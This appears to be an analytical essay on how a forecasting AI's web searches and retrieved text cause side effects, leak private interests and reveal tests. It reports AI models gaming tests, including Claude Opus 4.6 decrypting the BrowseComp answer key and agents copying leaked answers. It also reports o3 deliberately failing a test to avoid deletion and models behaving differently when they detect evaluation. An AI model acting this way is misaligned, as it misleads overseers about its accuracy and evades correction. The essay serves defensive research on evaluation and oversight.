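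Ben-Rephael and colleagues used the scores to study 2,669 US stocks between 2010 and 2015. When attention jumped on the day of an earnings announcement, the price moved more that day and drifted very little afterwards. This links professional investors' attention to prices, but it doesn't show that anyone trades because of the scores, so the banker's reaction in step 4 is plausible but undocumented. Using public sources doesn't avoid the problem either, because researchers also measure investors' attention by counting requests to EDGAR, the US securities regulator's filing system.

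### What WebGPT could send

OpenAI had to assess this kind of risk in 2021, when it gave a language model live access to the web. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only browser. The model could search, follow a link, scroll, go back, find text on a page, quote an extract and finish browsing. The browser ignored any other command. Searches went to Microsoft's Bing, and following a link sent a request to the linked site.

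Nakano and colleagues considered the risk from side effects "very low" because the model could only send queries and follow existing links, and it seemed far too weak to gain wider access. They noted that a model that could fill in forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its answer. Even if no human demonstrator had done this, reinforcement learning would probably reinforce the behavior once the model stumbled on it, much as live training can reinforce sending an email that makes an event easier to predict.

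They also argued that the burden of proof for giving models web access should grow with their capabilities, even during training. They suggested tripwire tests to catch exploitative behaviour early. OpenAI likewise acknowledged in its announcement of WebGPT that queries and followed links "can have side-effects", and that the risks increase with capability.

By that standard, an operator can learn little about current models from the 2021 rating. In the incidents that Anthropic found in July 2026, models used an open internet connection to get into real organizations' systems, which GPT-3 was far from being able to do.

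The restriction to existing links also gave limited protection, because following a link sends a GET request, and some websites make changes in response. A link can delete a page, log a user out or get a visitor banned. Browsers used to fetch links in advance to save time, and they became more cautious partly because of such accidents. A predictor's browser can avoid most of them by staying logged out, because sites rarely let anonymous visitors delete anything.

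A list of permitted commands also doesn't limit how many requests a system sends. The best version of WebGPT produced 64 answers to each question and kept the one a scoring model ranked highest. Each attempt could take up to 100 browsing actions, so a single question could involve up to 6,400, though many would only scroll or quote. A forecasting system that averages many runs multiplies its queries about Tarn in the same way.

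### Searches that become public pages

Anthropic found a more lasting side effect and described it in *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (March 2026). BrowseComp tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web. Some commercial websites automatically turn a search into a permanent page, with the query in its address, and search engines can then index the page. Over repeated test runs, agents' queries left such pages behind, and later agents found them. One agent correctly concluded that other AI agents had already searched for the same puzzle. (Whether a model recognizes the test itself is a separate problem.)

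A search that creates a page is a write, even if the tool that sent it is labeled read-only. The page also gives separate runs a shared memory that the scaffold can't erase. Agents working on the same question tend to write similar queries, so they are likely to find each other's pages without agreeing on where to leave them.

For Tarn, a search on a shop's website might create a page called "tarn shipping missed interest payment". The page is evidence only that somebody searched for those words, but a banker might find it, and a careless predictor could treat it as a rumour and raise its forecast.

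Anthropic found that blocking individual addresses wasn't enough, which makes sense if new searches keep creating new pages. Stopping the predictor from composing addresses at all should help more. To search a shop's website, an agent usually has to put its search terms into an address, and the Page tokens in the Tarn capability set don't allow that. The predictor could still open pages that other systems had created. The scaffold could discard results whose addresses closely match a recent query, but this would also discard some real articles, since publishers often put headlines in addresses.

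### What observers can work out from queries

A series of queries can reveal more than any one of them. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,001 research tasks, most of which required an agent to combine a company's private documents with public web pages. A second language model, acting as an observer, saw only the agent's web queries, in order, and tried to infer facts contained in the private documents.

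In one example, an agent searches twice for how much online traffic to a shop called Lee's Market grew in 2020. Its next query, for a different question, contains the figure 15%. An observer who sees all three queries can guess that the shop's traffic grew by 15%.

Gurung and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in two ways. The first rewarded only good research. The second also penalized queries that a classifier judged likely to leak private facts, either alone or combined with earlier queries.

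| Version of the model | Tasks fully solved | Tasks that leaked private facts | Web queries per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% | 3.8 |
| Trained for good research only | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
| Trained for good research and privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% | 5.1 |

Training only for good research made leaks more common, partly because the model sent more queries. The privacy penalty removed most of the leaks with only a small drop in solved tasks. Prompting the original model to avoid leaks was much less effective and left the leak rate at 25.5%.

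The measured rate also depends on the observer. When Claude Opus 4.7 played the observer and judged the results on 100 of the tasks, it found leaks in 14.3% of the privacy-trained model's runs. The weaker model in the main tests found them in 7.3% of runs on the same tasks. Both observers had an advantage over a real search company, which sees many users' queries mixed together and may see only some of an agent's queries.

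Privacy training is less useful for hiding an interest in Tarn. Training reduced the share of the model's queries that named the company from 42.9% to 16.8%, but a predictor that leaves out "Tarn" will probably miss the article about Tarn's loan. When Gurung and colleagues also removed every named person, place and organization from the privacy-trained model's queries, leaks fell to 1.1% of tasks, but the model solved only 52.6% of them.

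An internet provider can infer some of what a user asked a research agent from the websites the agent visits, without seeing any queries. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) found that research agents visit between 70 and 140 websites per question. Their attack used the sites' names and the timing of visits to recover over 73% of what a prompt asked about, by their own measure. It still worked when they hid 40% of the visits. The researchers assumed that the user had no virtual private network (VPN) or similar service to conceal the sites' names. They also tested defences, adding decoy questions and using fewer distinct sites, which reduced the attack's effectiveness by 29% on average and barely affected the agents' usefulness.

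### Requests addressed to people

Some useful facts aren't in any database or on any web page. A prediction might require someone to find out whether Tarn's largest ship is still in dry dock, and a scientific prediction might require an experiment. Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a competitive AI system would have to run experiments and ask targeted questions. They reply that audited scaffold code or people can do this, while the predictor only makes predictions.

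A request to a person is meant to make that person do something, so the operator should treat it as an output and check it as carefully as a published forecast. The check should cover wording as well as content, because a request for information can also spread alarm, as in "Please ask both banks whether they know about Tarn's $5.5 million shortfall."

A fixed menu takes the wording away from the predictor. For the Tarn forecast, the menu could have four entries:

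- Ask the investor's analyst to look for a newer cash figure in Tarn's public notices.
- Ask the analyst to look up where Tarn's ships are.
- Ask the analyst to check a calculation.
- Ask for nothing.

One choice from this menu conveys at most two bits. All the requests go to an analyst who works for the investor, and the text is the same each time. The analyst may still guess that the investor is worried about Tarn, so the operator should choose one who doesn't trade Tarn's bonds. A menu is also limited to questions that people thought of beforehand, but they can add entries between runs.

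The scaffold can then decide whether to send the request. It can first ask the predictor how much the result would help. Suppose the forecast is 0.2 now, and would become either 0.05 or 0.35, with equal probability, once the analyst replied. The expected Brier score would fall from 0.16 to

(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 2 = 0.1375

The scaffold can compare this improvement of 0.0225 with a minimum that the operator has set for the analyst's time.

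It should also check whether sending the request would affect Tarn. If the request only gathers information, the average forecast will stay at 0.2, as it does here. If the predictor instead expects a 0.3 chance of a missed payment if the request is sent, the request itself must be affecting the outcome.

The guardrail in Bengio and colleagues' design makes this kind of comparison for harms that people have specified. It measures the difference in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), between acting and abstaining. If a missed payment counts as a harm, the difference here is

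ln(0.3/0.7) − ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ 0.54

The scaffold would refuse the request if the operator had set the limit at, say, 0.1.

This check can miss some kinds of influence. A request that pushed the banks into an early decision might make the outcome more certain while leaving the average at 0.2. The check also relies on the predictor's own estimates, so an operator shouldn't use it as a reason to allow free-form requests.

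### Keeping queries away from outsiders

Fixed wording doesn't prevent a burst of reads from reaching Tarn's banks. To prevent that, the operator has to change how the system gets its documents.

| Remedy | What outsiders can still learn | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen archive | That the investor obtained the collection | The documents get older |
| Regular bulk download | The same, and when each copy was made | Storage, licence fees and some delay |
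| Fixed query schedule | Which companies and phrases are on the list | Many unnecessary queries, and no follow-up searches |
| Batching through an intermediary | The queries, but not directly who sent them | Trust in the intermediary, and some delay |
| Private information retrieval | When requests arrive, and how many | More computing, and usually the source's cooperation |

A frozen archive is a local copy of documents fixed at a known date, so searching it reveals no queries to other people. But an archive fixed on 29 November doesn't contain the 4 December article about Tarn's loan talks.

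Regular bulk downloads, such as the weekly copy of the filings database, keep the documents fresher without revealing an interest in Tarn. They are practical for a filings database but not for the whole web.

For recent news, the scaffold could send the same searches every morning, whatever the investor has asked. Searching for 200 shipping companies with three phrases each takes 600 queries a day. If the investor asks for two forecasts a day and each needs ten queries, that is 30 times as many queries as necessary. The search company sees the same traffic whether or not anyone is interested in Tarn. However, the searches can't depend on what the predictor finds, so "new credit line" has to be one of the three phrases already. Tarn also has to be on the list well before the week of its payment, because adding it that week would reveal the investor's interest.

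An intermediary can collect queries from many customers and send them on without the customers' names, but this doesn't guarantee anonymity. *CYCLOSA* (2018), a paper on a private web search system, cites evidence that a search engine with profiles of its users can link many anonymous queries back to the people who sent them. The system makes this harder by sending the real query and some fake ones along several paths, and by adapting its protection to how sensitive the query is.

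Anonymity also does little to hide the burst, because 600 anonymous requests for Tarn's filings would still put Tarn at the top of the vendor's list. The intermediary helps more if it stores each page and gives all 60 investors the same copy, so that the vendor gets ten requests instead of 600. A burst of fake queries about one of Tarn's healthy rivals might even start a rumour about that company.

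### Private information retrieval

Chor, Goldreich and colleagues, in *Private Information Retrieval*, use an example much like Tarn's. An investor wants to look up a stock's value without revealing which stock it is. They call a method private if the query that a server receives is equally likely whichever record the customer wants. For any records i and j, and any possible query q,

Pr(server receives q, if the customer wants i) = Pr(server receives q, if the customer wants j)

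This is a version of noninterference for random queries. It concerns only the choice of record.

Chor and colleagues prove that with only one server, perfect privacy takes as much communication as downloading the whole database. The exchange has to look the same whichever record the customer wants, so it must contain enough information to recover every record. Two servers with identical copies need much less communication, provided they don't compare the queries they receive.

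Suppose the database has one bit for each of four companies, which is 1 if the company has issued a warning about its debts.

| Number | Company | Bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arden | 0 |
| 2 | Brask | 1 |
| 3 | Tarn | 1 |
| 4 | Voss | 1 |

The scaffold can look up Tarn's bit as follows:

1. It tosses a coin for each company to choose a random set. This time the set is {1, 4}.
2. It sends {1, 4} to the first server.
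3. It adds Tarn to the set, or would remove Tarn if the set already included it, and sends the result, {1, 3, 4}, to the second server.
4. Each server adds up the bits for its set and replies with 0 if the total is even or 1 if it is odd. The first server's total is 0 + 1 = 1, so it replies 1. The second server's total is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so it replies 0.
5. The replies differ, so Tarn's bit is 1. If they had matched, it would be 0.

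The method works because every company except Tarn is in both sets or in neither, so only Tarn's bit can make the replies differ. Each server receives one of 16 possible sets, and all 16 are equally likely no matter which company the scaffold is looking up.

For whole documents, the servers do the same calculation on every bit position. If the vendor has 10,000 filings of one megabyte each, the scaffold sends each server 10,000 bits to specify the set and gets one megabyte back from each. That is about twice the traffic of an ordinary download, while copying everything would take 10 gigabytes. Each server also has to combine about half of its 10 gigabytes for every request, which is probably a larger burden than the traffic.

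The vendor can still see when requests arrive. Six hundred requests on one Monday would suggest that something is happening but wouldn't reveal which company it concerns, so the vendor couldn't list Tarn as attracting unusual interest.

Chor and colleagues defend the assumption that the servers don't cooperate by arguing that a provider caught breaking it would suffer severe damage, like a bank caught committing fraud. They advise customers who have more to lose than the provider not to rely on this assumption. It would also mean little if one vendor ran both servers.

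A vendor may not want to offer private retrieval. *SPIDER* (Dvir, Hale and colleagues, 2026) points out that it can conflict with a provider's business model and its efforts to prevent abuse. A vendor that sells attention scores would lose the data used to calculate them.

SPIDER works with an ordinary server that doesn't cooperate. The customer first reads the entire database and stores many random combinations of records. To retrieve Tarn's filing later, the customer picks a combination that includes it, requests all the other records in that combination and subtracts them. With 10,000 filings, each combination contains 100, so the customer has to download 99 filings to read one. The method also only works if the database doesn't change. An operator who has read all 10 gigabytes should usually just keep them, so SPIDER makes more sense for collections too large to store.

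### Private web search

These methods assume that the customer knows which record to request. A search is harder because the server has to find relevant documents without learning the query. *Hybrid privacy-aware semantic search* (2026) cites results for Tiptoe, a system that did this across 360 million web pages using 45 servers. Each query took 2.7 seconds and 56.9 mebibytes of traffic. Ten searches for the Tarn forecast would therefore take 27 seconds and 569 mebibytes, which an investor could easily handle.

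The loss of accuracy may matter more. *A Unified Benchmark for Privacy-preserving Vector Search* (2026) compared Tiptoe with four other schemes on a collection of 100,000 passages. Tiptoe found about 28% of the results it should have found, while the others ran at settings that found about 90%. A predictor that relied on Tiptoe could easily miss the one article about Tarn's loan.

Newer designs do better on smaller collections. *Spruce* (2026) describes a system with two servers that don't cooperate. The system answers in 0.06 to 1.09 seconds and keeps 93.9% to 97.3% of the ranking quality of an unprotected search. In *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* (2026), protecting searches of 2.68 million passages added 0.12 to 0.57 seconds to a process that took 5.75 seconds without protection. These delays are trivial for a forecast about a payment in March. The main obstacle is that a search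 company would have to adopt such a system.

Until one does, the investor can combine simpler remedies. The filings can come from the weekly copy and most news from the morning schedule. The scaffold can then allow perhaps two live searches per forecast, only for questions these sources don't answer.

### Logs for auditors

All of these remedies hide queries from outsiders, but the operator still needs to know what the queries were. Nakano and colleagues consider it an advantage of WebGPT that people can inspect its whole browsing process. For instance, the operator's log can show that a predictor has started searching for bankers by name, which its forecasts would not reveal.

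People who read the log can also react to it. Suppose the investor's compliance officer opens the log on 8 March, sees the query "Tarn Shipping emergency lender" and mentions it to the trading desk, which sells its Tarn bonds. The predictor's answer may still have been 0.2, and the query may have been routine. The predictor's tool call has then affected the market through a log kept for safety. Gurung and colleagues list a logging layer as one place where their observer could be.

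Sealing the log until the outcome is known can reduce this problem. The scaffold encrypts each entry and gives the auditor a fingerprint, a short code computed from the log that would no longer match if anyone changed an entry. After 15 March, the auditor receives the key, checks the fingerprint and reads the queries. By then, nobody can use them to influence the payment.

The drawback of a sealed log is that it delays review. If the predictor began sending suspicious queries in December, nobody would read them until March. Anthropic's misconfigured test environments went unnoticed for about three months even without a sealed log.

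A program can watch for known problems in the meantime. It can read every query immediately, stop a run that breaks a rule, and send the operator one of four fixed messages a day:

- No problem found.
- The predictor exceeded a limit.
- The predictor requested something that wasn't on the allowlist.
- A person should open the log.

Four possible messages carry at most two bits a day, so the predictor has little opportunity to influence anyone through them. Opening the log early could require two people who have no part in trading Tarn's bonds, and the operator could record their reason.

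The program will miss problems that nobody has thought of, so an operator has to decide how much influence to accept in exchange for faster human review. With a new predictor, it seems better to have a few people who are kept away from trading read the queries promptly, because one person's reaction to a query is a small risk compared with months of unnoticed misbehaviour. Sealing becomes more attractive once the system has a long record of ordinary queries, or if a rumour could easily move the markets being forecast.

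With a local archive or private information retrieval, only the operator has a readable record of the queries. An intermediary creates another record, so the investor should ask how long the intermediary keeps it. Gurung and colleagues' stronger observer found about twice as many leaks in the privacy-trained model's queries, so future models may find still more in old logs.

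## Limiting what retrieved text tells the predictor about itself

A read-only permission doesn't restrict what retrieved text is about. If the investor's predictor searches for news of Tarn in January 2027, one result might be an article about AI forecasts of Tarn's default, including the predictor's own.

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is, who runs it, and whether it is in training, in a test or in real use. Retrieval could add to it in several ways:

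| What the predictor finds | Example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Its developer | An interview with the company's founder | It leans towards the founder's opinions |
| Its training method | A paper on how the developer scores forecasts | It works out which habits earned rewards |
| Its test questions | A public dataset with the answers | It copies them, or behaves differently in tests |
| Its own past forecasts | A newsletter that quotes its 0.2 for Tarn | It counts the same evidence twice |
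| Reactions to them | "Tarn bonds fall after AI forecast" | It learns how strongly its answers move people |

Reading search results about itself and its maker was enough to change the answers of xAI's chatbot Grok 4. In July 2025, xAI explained that when users asked the new model for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what xAI or the company's founder, Elon Musk, had said on the subject, so as to match them. xAI also said that when users asked for the model's surname, it searched the web and picked up "MechaHitler" from a viral meme about something Grok had called itself.

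### Weights, prompt and retrieval

A model can also learn about itself in training, and restricting its tools does not remove this knowledge, which is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the model's public web data run up to May 2025, so it may know what people had written by then about earlier Claude models and popular tests.

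It can be hard to tell from a log whether an agent learned something from a search or already knew it. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes research on three models using BrowseComp, which tests whether agents can find obscure facts online. The models solved many of its questions in very few search turns. On LiveBrowseComp, a version with time-sensitive questions, those quick solutions disappeared and searches took far more turns. The researchers concluded that the agents had often guessed from memory on the older test and then searched for confirmation.

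A model can infer other facts from its prompt and its tools. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this problem in the company's own safety tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a news report in Spanish, says OpenAI found that stronger models more easily notice inconsistent tool results, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular reaction. Newer models may therefore find a test artificial even if it looked realistic to older ones.

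An operator can limit retrieval more directly than the other two sources, but a model can combine all three, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when Anthropic ran it on BrowseComp.

### How Claude Opus 4.6 recognized BrowseComp

BrowseComp has 1,266 problems. In Anthropic's multi-agent setup, a coordinating copy of the model had no tools and delegated the research to other copies, which could search the web, open pages and run code.

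The system reached its answer through leaked benchmark material in 11 of the problems (0.87%). With a single agent, Anthropic found three such solutions (0.24%). The difference probably arose because the system ran more searches, and each search is another chance to come across a leak.

Two of the 11 cases began without any leak. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes how the model got to the answers:

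1. It searched normally and failed. In one case it made hundreds of unsuccessful searches in twelve languages and processed about 30 million tokens (pieces of words).
2. It noticed that the question was extremely specific and began to suspect that it came from an exam or a benchmark.
3. It went through the benchmarks it knew of. It ruled out one called GAIA after checking 122 of its questions, and eventually identified BrowseComp.
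4. It found BrowseComp's public code, which contained both the method for encrypting the answers and the password.
5. Its web tool couldn't read the encrypted file, so it found another copy on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. It then wrote a program that decrypted all 1,266 answers.

In one case the model checked the decrypted answer with an ordinary search before submitting it. In the other it submitted the answer directly.

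The model's suspicion that it was being tested came from the prompt, its list of candidate benchmarks probably came from its weights, and the answer key came from retrieval. A perfect filter on the search results would have kept out the answer key but would not have prevented the suspicion.

The model tried the same strategy on 16 other problems and failed, for example because a site required a login. In four cases it searched for the benchmark instead of doing the research, and never gave a usable answer.

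The leaks had little effect on the overall score. After Anthropic blocked them and reran the 11 problems, the model still solved eight, and its multi-agent score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. The model's method matters more to a predictor's operator, because it required only reading and calculation. A read-only allowlist would have permitted every step, and a sandbox without network access could have run the decryption program if the model had pasted in the encrypted text. A limit of ten searches, as in the Tarn capability set, would have been a better obstacle, since the model turned to the benchmark only after hundreds of searches had failed.

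Anthropic doesn't regard the episode as an alignment failure, because nobody had told the model to avoid such material. That seems fair, since the model was asked to find the answer and did. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari) describes a similar case at OpenAI, known as the Hugging Face incident, in which models became so focused on solving a cybersecurity test that they tried to obtain information about the test itself.

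### Search-time contamination

A search agent can retrieve the test it is taking without suspecting that it is being tested. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) studied three search agents from Perplexity on three general benchmarks not designed for testing web search. They recorded every source the agents retrieved and counted the questions for which at least one source was a Hugging Face copy of the benchmark with its answers.

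| Benchmark | Questions for which agents found the labelled dataset |
|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 3.4% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 1.0% to 1.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 1.9% to 4.2% |

In one log, an agent worked out an answer, found a different one in the dataset, and submitted the dataset's answer. To check whether the leaks improved the scores, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran the affected questions. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. The leaks had a modest effect on the overall scores because they affected so few questions.

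Han and colleagues also tried search agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in 2025, which almost never retrieved a page from Hugging Face. They suspected that the agents' tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had downloaded an answer key from the same site, so newer tools may be able to read leaked answers that older ones can't.

Agents that search the web are more likely to find a test's answers online when the test is older. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an agent called Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions and estimated that leaked answers raised its scores by up to 4%. The agent found answers online for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an early benchmark, compared with about 1% in the more recent MedXpertQA.

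Wang and colleagues also counted a milder leak, in which the search results include an address that points to a benchmark or to a site that often hosts benchmarks. This happened for about 41% of the MedXpertQA questions. The figure overstates the problem, since a result from a general site such as GitHub was enough to count. But a predictor can infer from such an address that a question comes from a test, even if the answer stays hidden. It can infer the same from web pages created by earlier agents' queries.

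When retrieved text reveals the answer to a forecasting benchmark question, it gives the predictor information from the future, which spoils the measurement of accuracy. Revealing the benchmark's name instead gives the predictor a reason to treat the question differently from the ones it gets in real use.

### How knowing about a test changes the answers

Even an honest predictor with no goals may answer differently in a test. Suppose one in ten companies like Tarn misses a payment, so the odds start at 1 to 9. The accounts and the loan article together multiply the odds by 2.25, raising them to 1 to 4, or a probability of 0.2.

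Now suppose the predictor recognizes the question as part of a benchmark in which half of the companies defaulted. The odds start at 1 to 1, the same evidence raises them to 2.25 to 1, and the probability is 0.69. That is correct for a question from that benchmark, but part of the predictor's good score comes from information about how the questions were chosen, which it won't have when a real investor asks about Tarn.

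A model with preferences about its own future could even give wrong answers deliberately because of something it reads about itself. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. They gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test along with a hidden note stating that high-scoring models would be deleted. In the case described, o3 worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test. A predictor could come across a similar statement in a news article about its developer's plans. Scientist AI's training is supposed to prevent it from having preferences about its own future, but the predictors built so far start from ordinary language models.

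A model's belief about the purpose of a test can matter more than whether it recognizes that it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in an OpenAI safety test with their behaviour in similar real coding sessions. The test measured whether agents respect warnings they come across during a task. According to Infobae, all six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

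The models' guesses about the test may explain much of this. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting planted instructions, which would be a reason to ignore a warning, it succeeded 22.8% of the time. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Saying only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong objective changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The test cases were only approximately matched to real sessions, but the second experiment didn't depend on that matching.

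A newer model may react to less information. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the effect of adding one line to the prompt of a task that tempts models to cheat: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single environment. The added line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding.

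Developers don't always measure these effects. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal state linked its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticizes Anthropic for publishing little or nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

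This evidence suggests that an operator with limited time should filter out descriptions of what a test measures before pages that merely mention that tests exist. A document would be especially damaging if it explained that an auditor plants a fake loan offer and then checks whether its terms appear in search queries. A predictor that read it could pass the audit and still leak a real offer.

### Forecasts that come back as evidence

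A predictor's old answers can mislead it even if it has no idea that they are its own. Suppose the investor publishes the 0.2 forecast for Tarn, and a newsletter reports that "analysts using AI see a 20% chance of default". The next run retrieves the newsletter and treats it as the view of an independent expert with equally strong evidence. It multiplies the odds by 2.25 a second time:

0.25 × 2.25 = 0.5625, which is a probability of 0.36

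If the investor publishes that figure too, and the same mistake recurs in later runs, the forecast rises to 0.56 and then to 0.74, even though nothing has happened to Tarn.

The correct treatment depends on how the old forecast came about. If the predictor calculated it entirely from evidence E, and the new run also has E, the old forecast f adds no information about Tarn:

P(default | E, f) = P(default | E)

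This holds only as long as nobody reacts to the forecast f. Once the banks have read the newsletter, the forecast also affects what they do next. The predictor should therefore consider that the forecast may have frightened the banks, while still giving it no weight as an expert opinion.

An old forecast can also reveal information that the new run is not supposed to have. In the two-phase design, the predictor reads the bank's confidential loan offer only after it has lost its permission to search. Suppose the offer is generous and the published forecast drops from 0.2 to 0.05. Although the scaffold discarded the first run's context, the next run reads about the drop during its search phase, infers that the offer was generous, and can put that conclusion into a query.

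When a newsletter prints a predictor's old answers, later runs can retrieve them. This can also give the predictor the kind of memory that could turn Scientist AI into an agent. The simplest way to prevent all of these problems is to withhold each forecast until the event has resolved. A private investor can do this easily, but it defeats the purpose of a public forecasting service.

### Why some self-knowledge is harmless or necessary

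Knowing about a test lets a model behave differently but doesn't give it a reason to. A predictor that has no preferences about its future can read an article about its own replacement and still answer 0.2. With restricted tools, a predictor can act on what it knows only through its choice of what to read next and its answer. On this view, an operator should focus on training and on closing those remaining channels, and let the predictor read anything about itself.

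The weakness in this argument is that a predictor's reason for cheating doesn't have to be sinister. Opus 4.6 was only looking for the right answer, and a predictor trained on the Brier score has a similar incentive, because reading the outcome reduces its expected score almost to zero. This kind of cheating doesn't directly harm outsiders, since a live question asked in December about the following March has no answer key yet, but it misleads the operator about how accurate or well behaved the predictor is.

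Some information about itself also helps the predictor make better forecasts. In the earlier example, the banks read the forecast f and the chance of a missed payment becomes 0.1 + 0.8f. To find the forecast that stays accurate, which is 0.5, the predictor needs information about roughly how strongly banks react to forecasts. The best evidence would be articles about their reactions to earlier ones. If a filter removed all of those articles, the predictor might forecast as if nobody reacts and publish 0.1, which would make the real chance 0.18.

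To account for the effect of a published forecast, the predictor needs information on whether a number will be published, who will read it, and how similar readers have behaved. The scaffold can put the first two facts in the question, and the archive can include studies of how markets react to forecasts in general. The predictor doesn't need its own name for this. Its developer's identity, its training method and the contents of its tests also seldom help with a question about, for example, a shipping company, so an operator can remove them with little loss of accuracy.

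### Filters and their gaps

| Remedy | What it keeps out | What still gets in | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date cut-off | Anything published later | Older documents about the system, and pages with missing dates | Recent evidence |
| Removing documents about the system | Articles and datasets that name it | Copies and paraphrases | Other evidence in the same documents |
| Blocking search terms | Results of direct searches | Results of indirect searches, and hints from the refusals | Forecasts about AI companies |
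| Recording text as claims by a source | Nothing | Everything, with its origin attached | Extra processing |

**Date cut-offs.** Han and colleagues limited searches to the period before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell, which suggests that later pages had raised them, though some of those pages may have contained legitimate evidence. The filter also relied on Perplexity's recorded page dates, so it could fail to exclude undated pages. A frozen archive is safer because it can't contain anything written after it was copied.

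A cut-off suits tests on old questions better than live forecasts. If the developer released the predictor in June 2026, a cut-off in May would remove nearly all the press coverage of it, but also Tarn's September accounts and the December article about the loan.

The operator can search the archive for the system's name, its developer and its known tests, and delete any documents that match. Copies are the main difficulty. Han and colleagues point out that when an owner restricts access to a dataset, anyone who already has access can upload it again under another name.

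A language model can look for copies that a list of names would miss. Wang and colleagues used one to detect leaked answers. Compared with human labels on one benchmark, it raised no false alarms but missed one leak in six. If an archive contained five copies of a document and the filter had an independent five-in-six chance of catching each, the chance that at least one got through would be

1 − (5/6)⁵ ≈ 0.6

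In practice the misses wouldn't be independent, because a filter that misses one copy will probably miss an identical one. This raises both the chance that the filter catches every copy and the chance that it misses every copy.

When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, it blocked certain web addresses for both searching and opening pages. Another model then reviewed every transcript for leaks, people checked the ones it flagged, and Anthropic marked the answers as wrong where a leak was confirmed. An improved version of the review later found three more leaks. An operator can copy this procedure for tests, but the review comes too late for a live forecast that somebody has already used.

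The scaffold could refuse any query that contains the developer's name, but the refusal itself can reveal who the developer is. If the predictor searches for ten AI companies and the scaffold refuses only one, the predictor can guess which company made it without retrieving any document about itself. Returning an empty result for a famous company would reveal just as much. Blocking all ten names would fix this, but it would make the predictor useless for questions about the AI industry. It also wouldn't prevent indirect searches. Opus 4.6 identified BrowseComp by eliminating other benchmarks, even though the question didn't name it.

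Recording each document as a claim by its source, as Bengio and colleagues require, doesn't hide anything from the predictor. A credible article stating that the question comes from a benchmark will still persuade it, as it should. Attribution is more useful against planted articles and recycled forecasts, because the predictor can consider where a claim came from.

To handle recycled forecasts, the scaffold can keep a private register of each forecast it has published and the evidence behind it. When a newsletter quotes one, the scaffold can add a note: "This figure is an automated forecast based on Tarn's September accounts and the loan article of 4 December." The note helps the predictor avoid counting that evidence twice but doesn't reveal that the predictor made the forecast. The scaffold can miss a match if the newsletter writes "about one in five" instead of "20%" or averages several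 forecasts.

It is better to test a predictor on material it can't find through search. Wang and colleagues recommend private test sets or newly generated questions, along with isolated sandboxes and search logs that auditors can read. Any answer key should be encrypted with a password that isn't in public code.

### What the predictor can still infer

Even if the filters block every document about the predictor, the predictor may still be able to recognize a test from the state of the archive.

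Imagine that half of its runs are tests and half are real forecasts. In real use, nine searches in ten for a company's name return something from the past week. In tests, the operator uses an archive that stops a month before the question's date, and only one search in twenty returns a page that seems more recent, because of a dating error. If the predictor searches for Tarn and finds nothing from the past week, the probability that it is in a test is

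0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) ≈ 0.90

A single empty search has moved it from 0.5 to 0.9. A filter can cause the same problem, for example if it hides every article about AI forecasts from a predictor that knows from its training that newspapers often publish such articles.

The remedy is to make tests and real use look alike. If everything the predictor reads has the same distribution in both, then its behaviour has the same distribution too, whatever its goals, because it has nothing on which to base a difference. A weaker version of this holds when the match is imperfect. Suppose somebody sees everything the predictor reads in a run, and has to guess whether the run is a test or real. If even the best possible guesser is right in only a fraction a of cases, with equal numbers of each, then the rate of any behaviour can differ between tests and real use by at most

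2a − 1

At *a* = 0.5 the difference is zero, and at *a* = 0.55 it is at most ten percentage points. Using the same delayed archive for tests and real forecasts would bring *a* closer to 0.5.

There is some evidence that this can work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated coding work inside an AI company, built to test whether models would sabotage safety research. With a realistic scaffold, four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did little better than chance at telling the simulations from real use. But the bound depends on the best possible guesser, and these models may have missed cues that a better guesser would notice.

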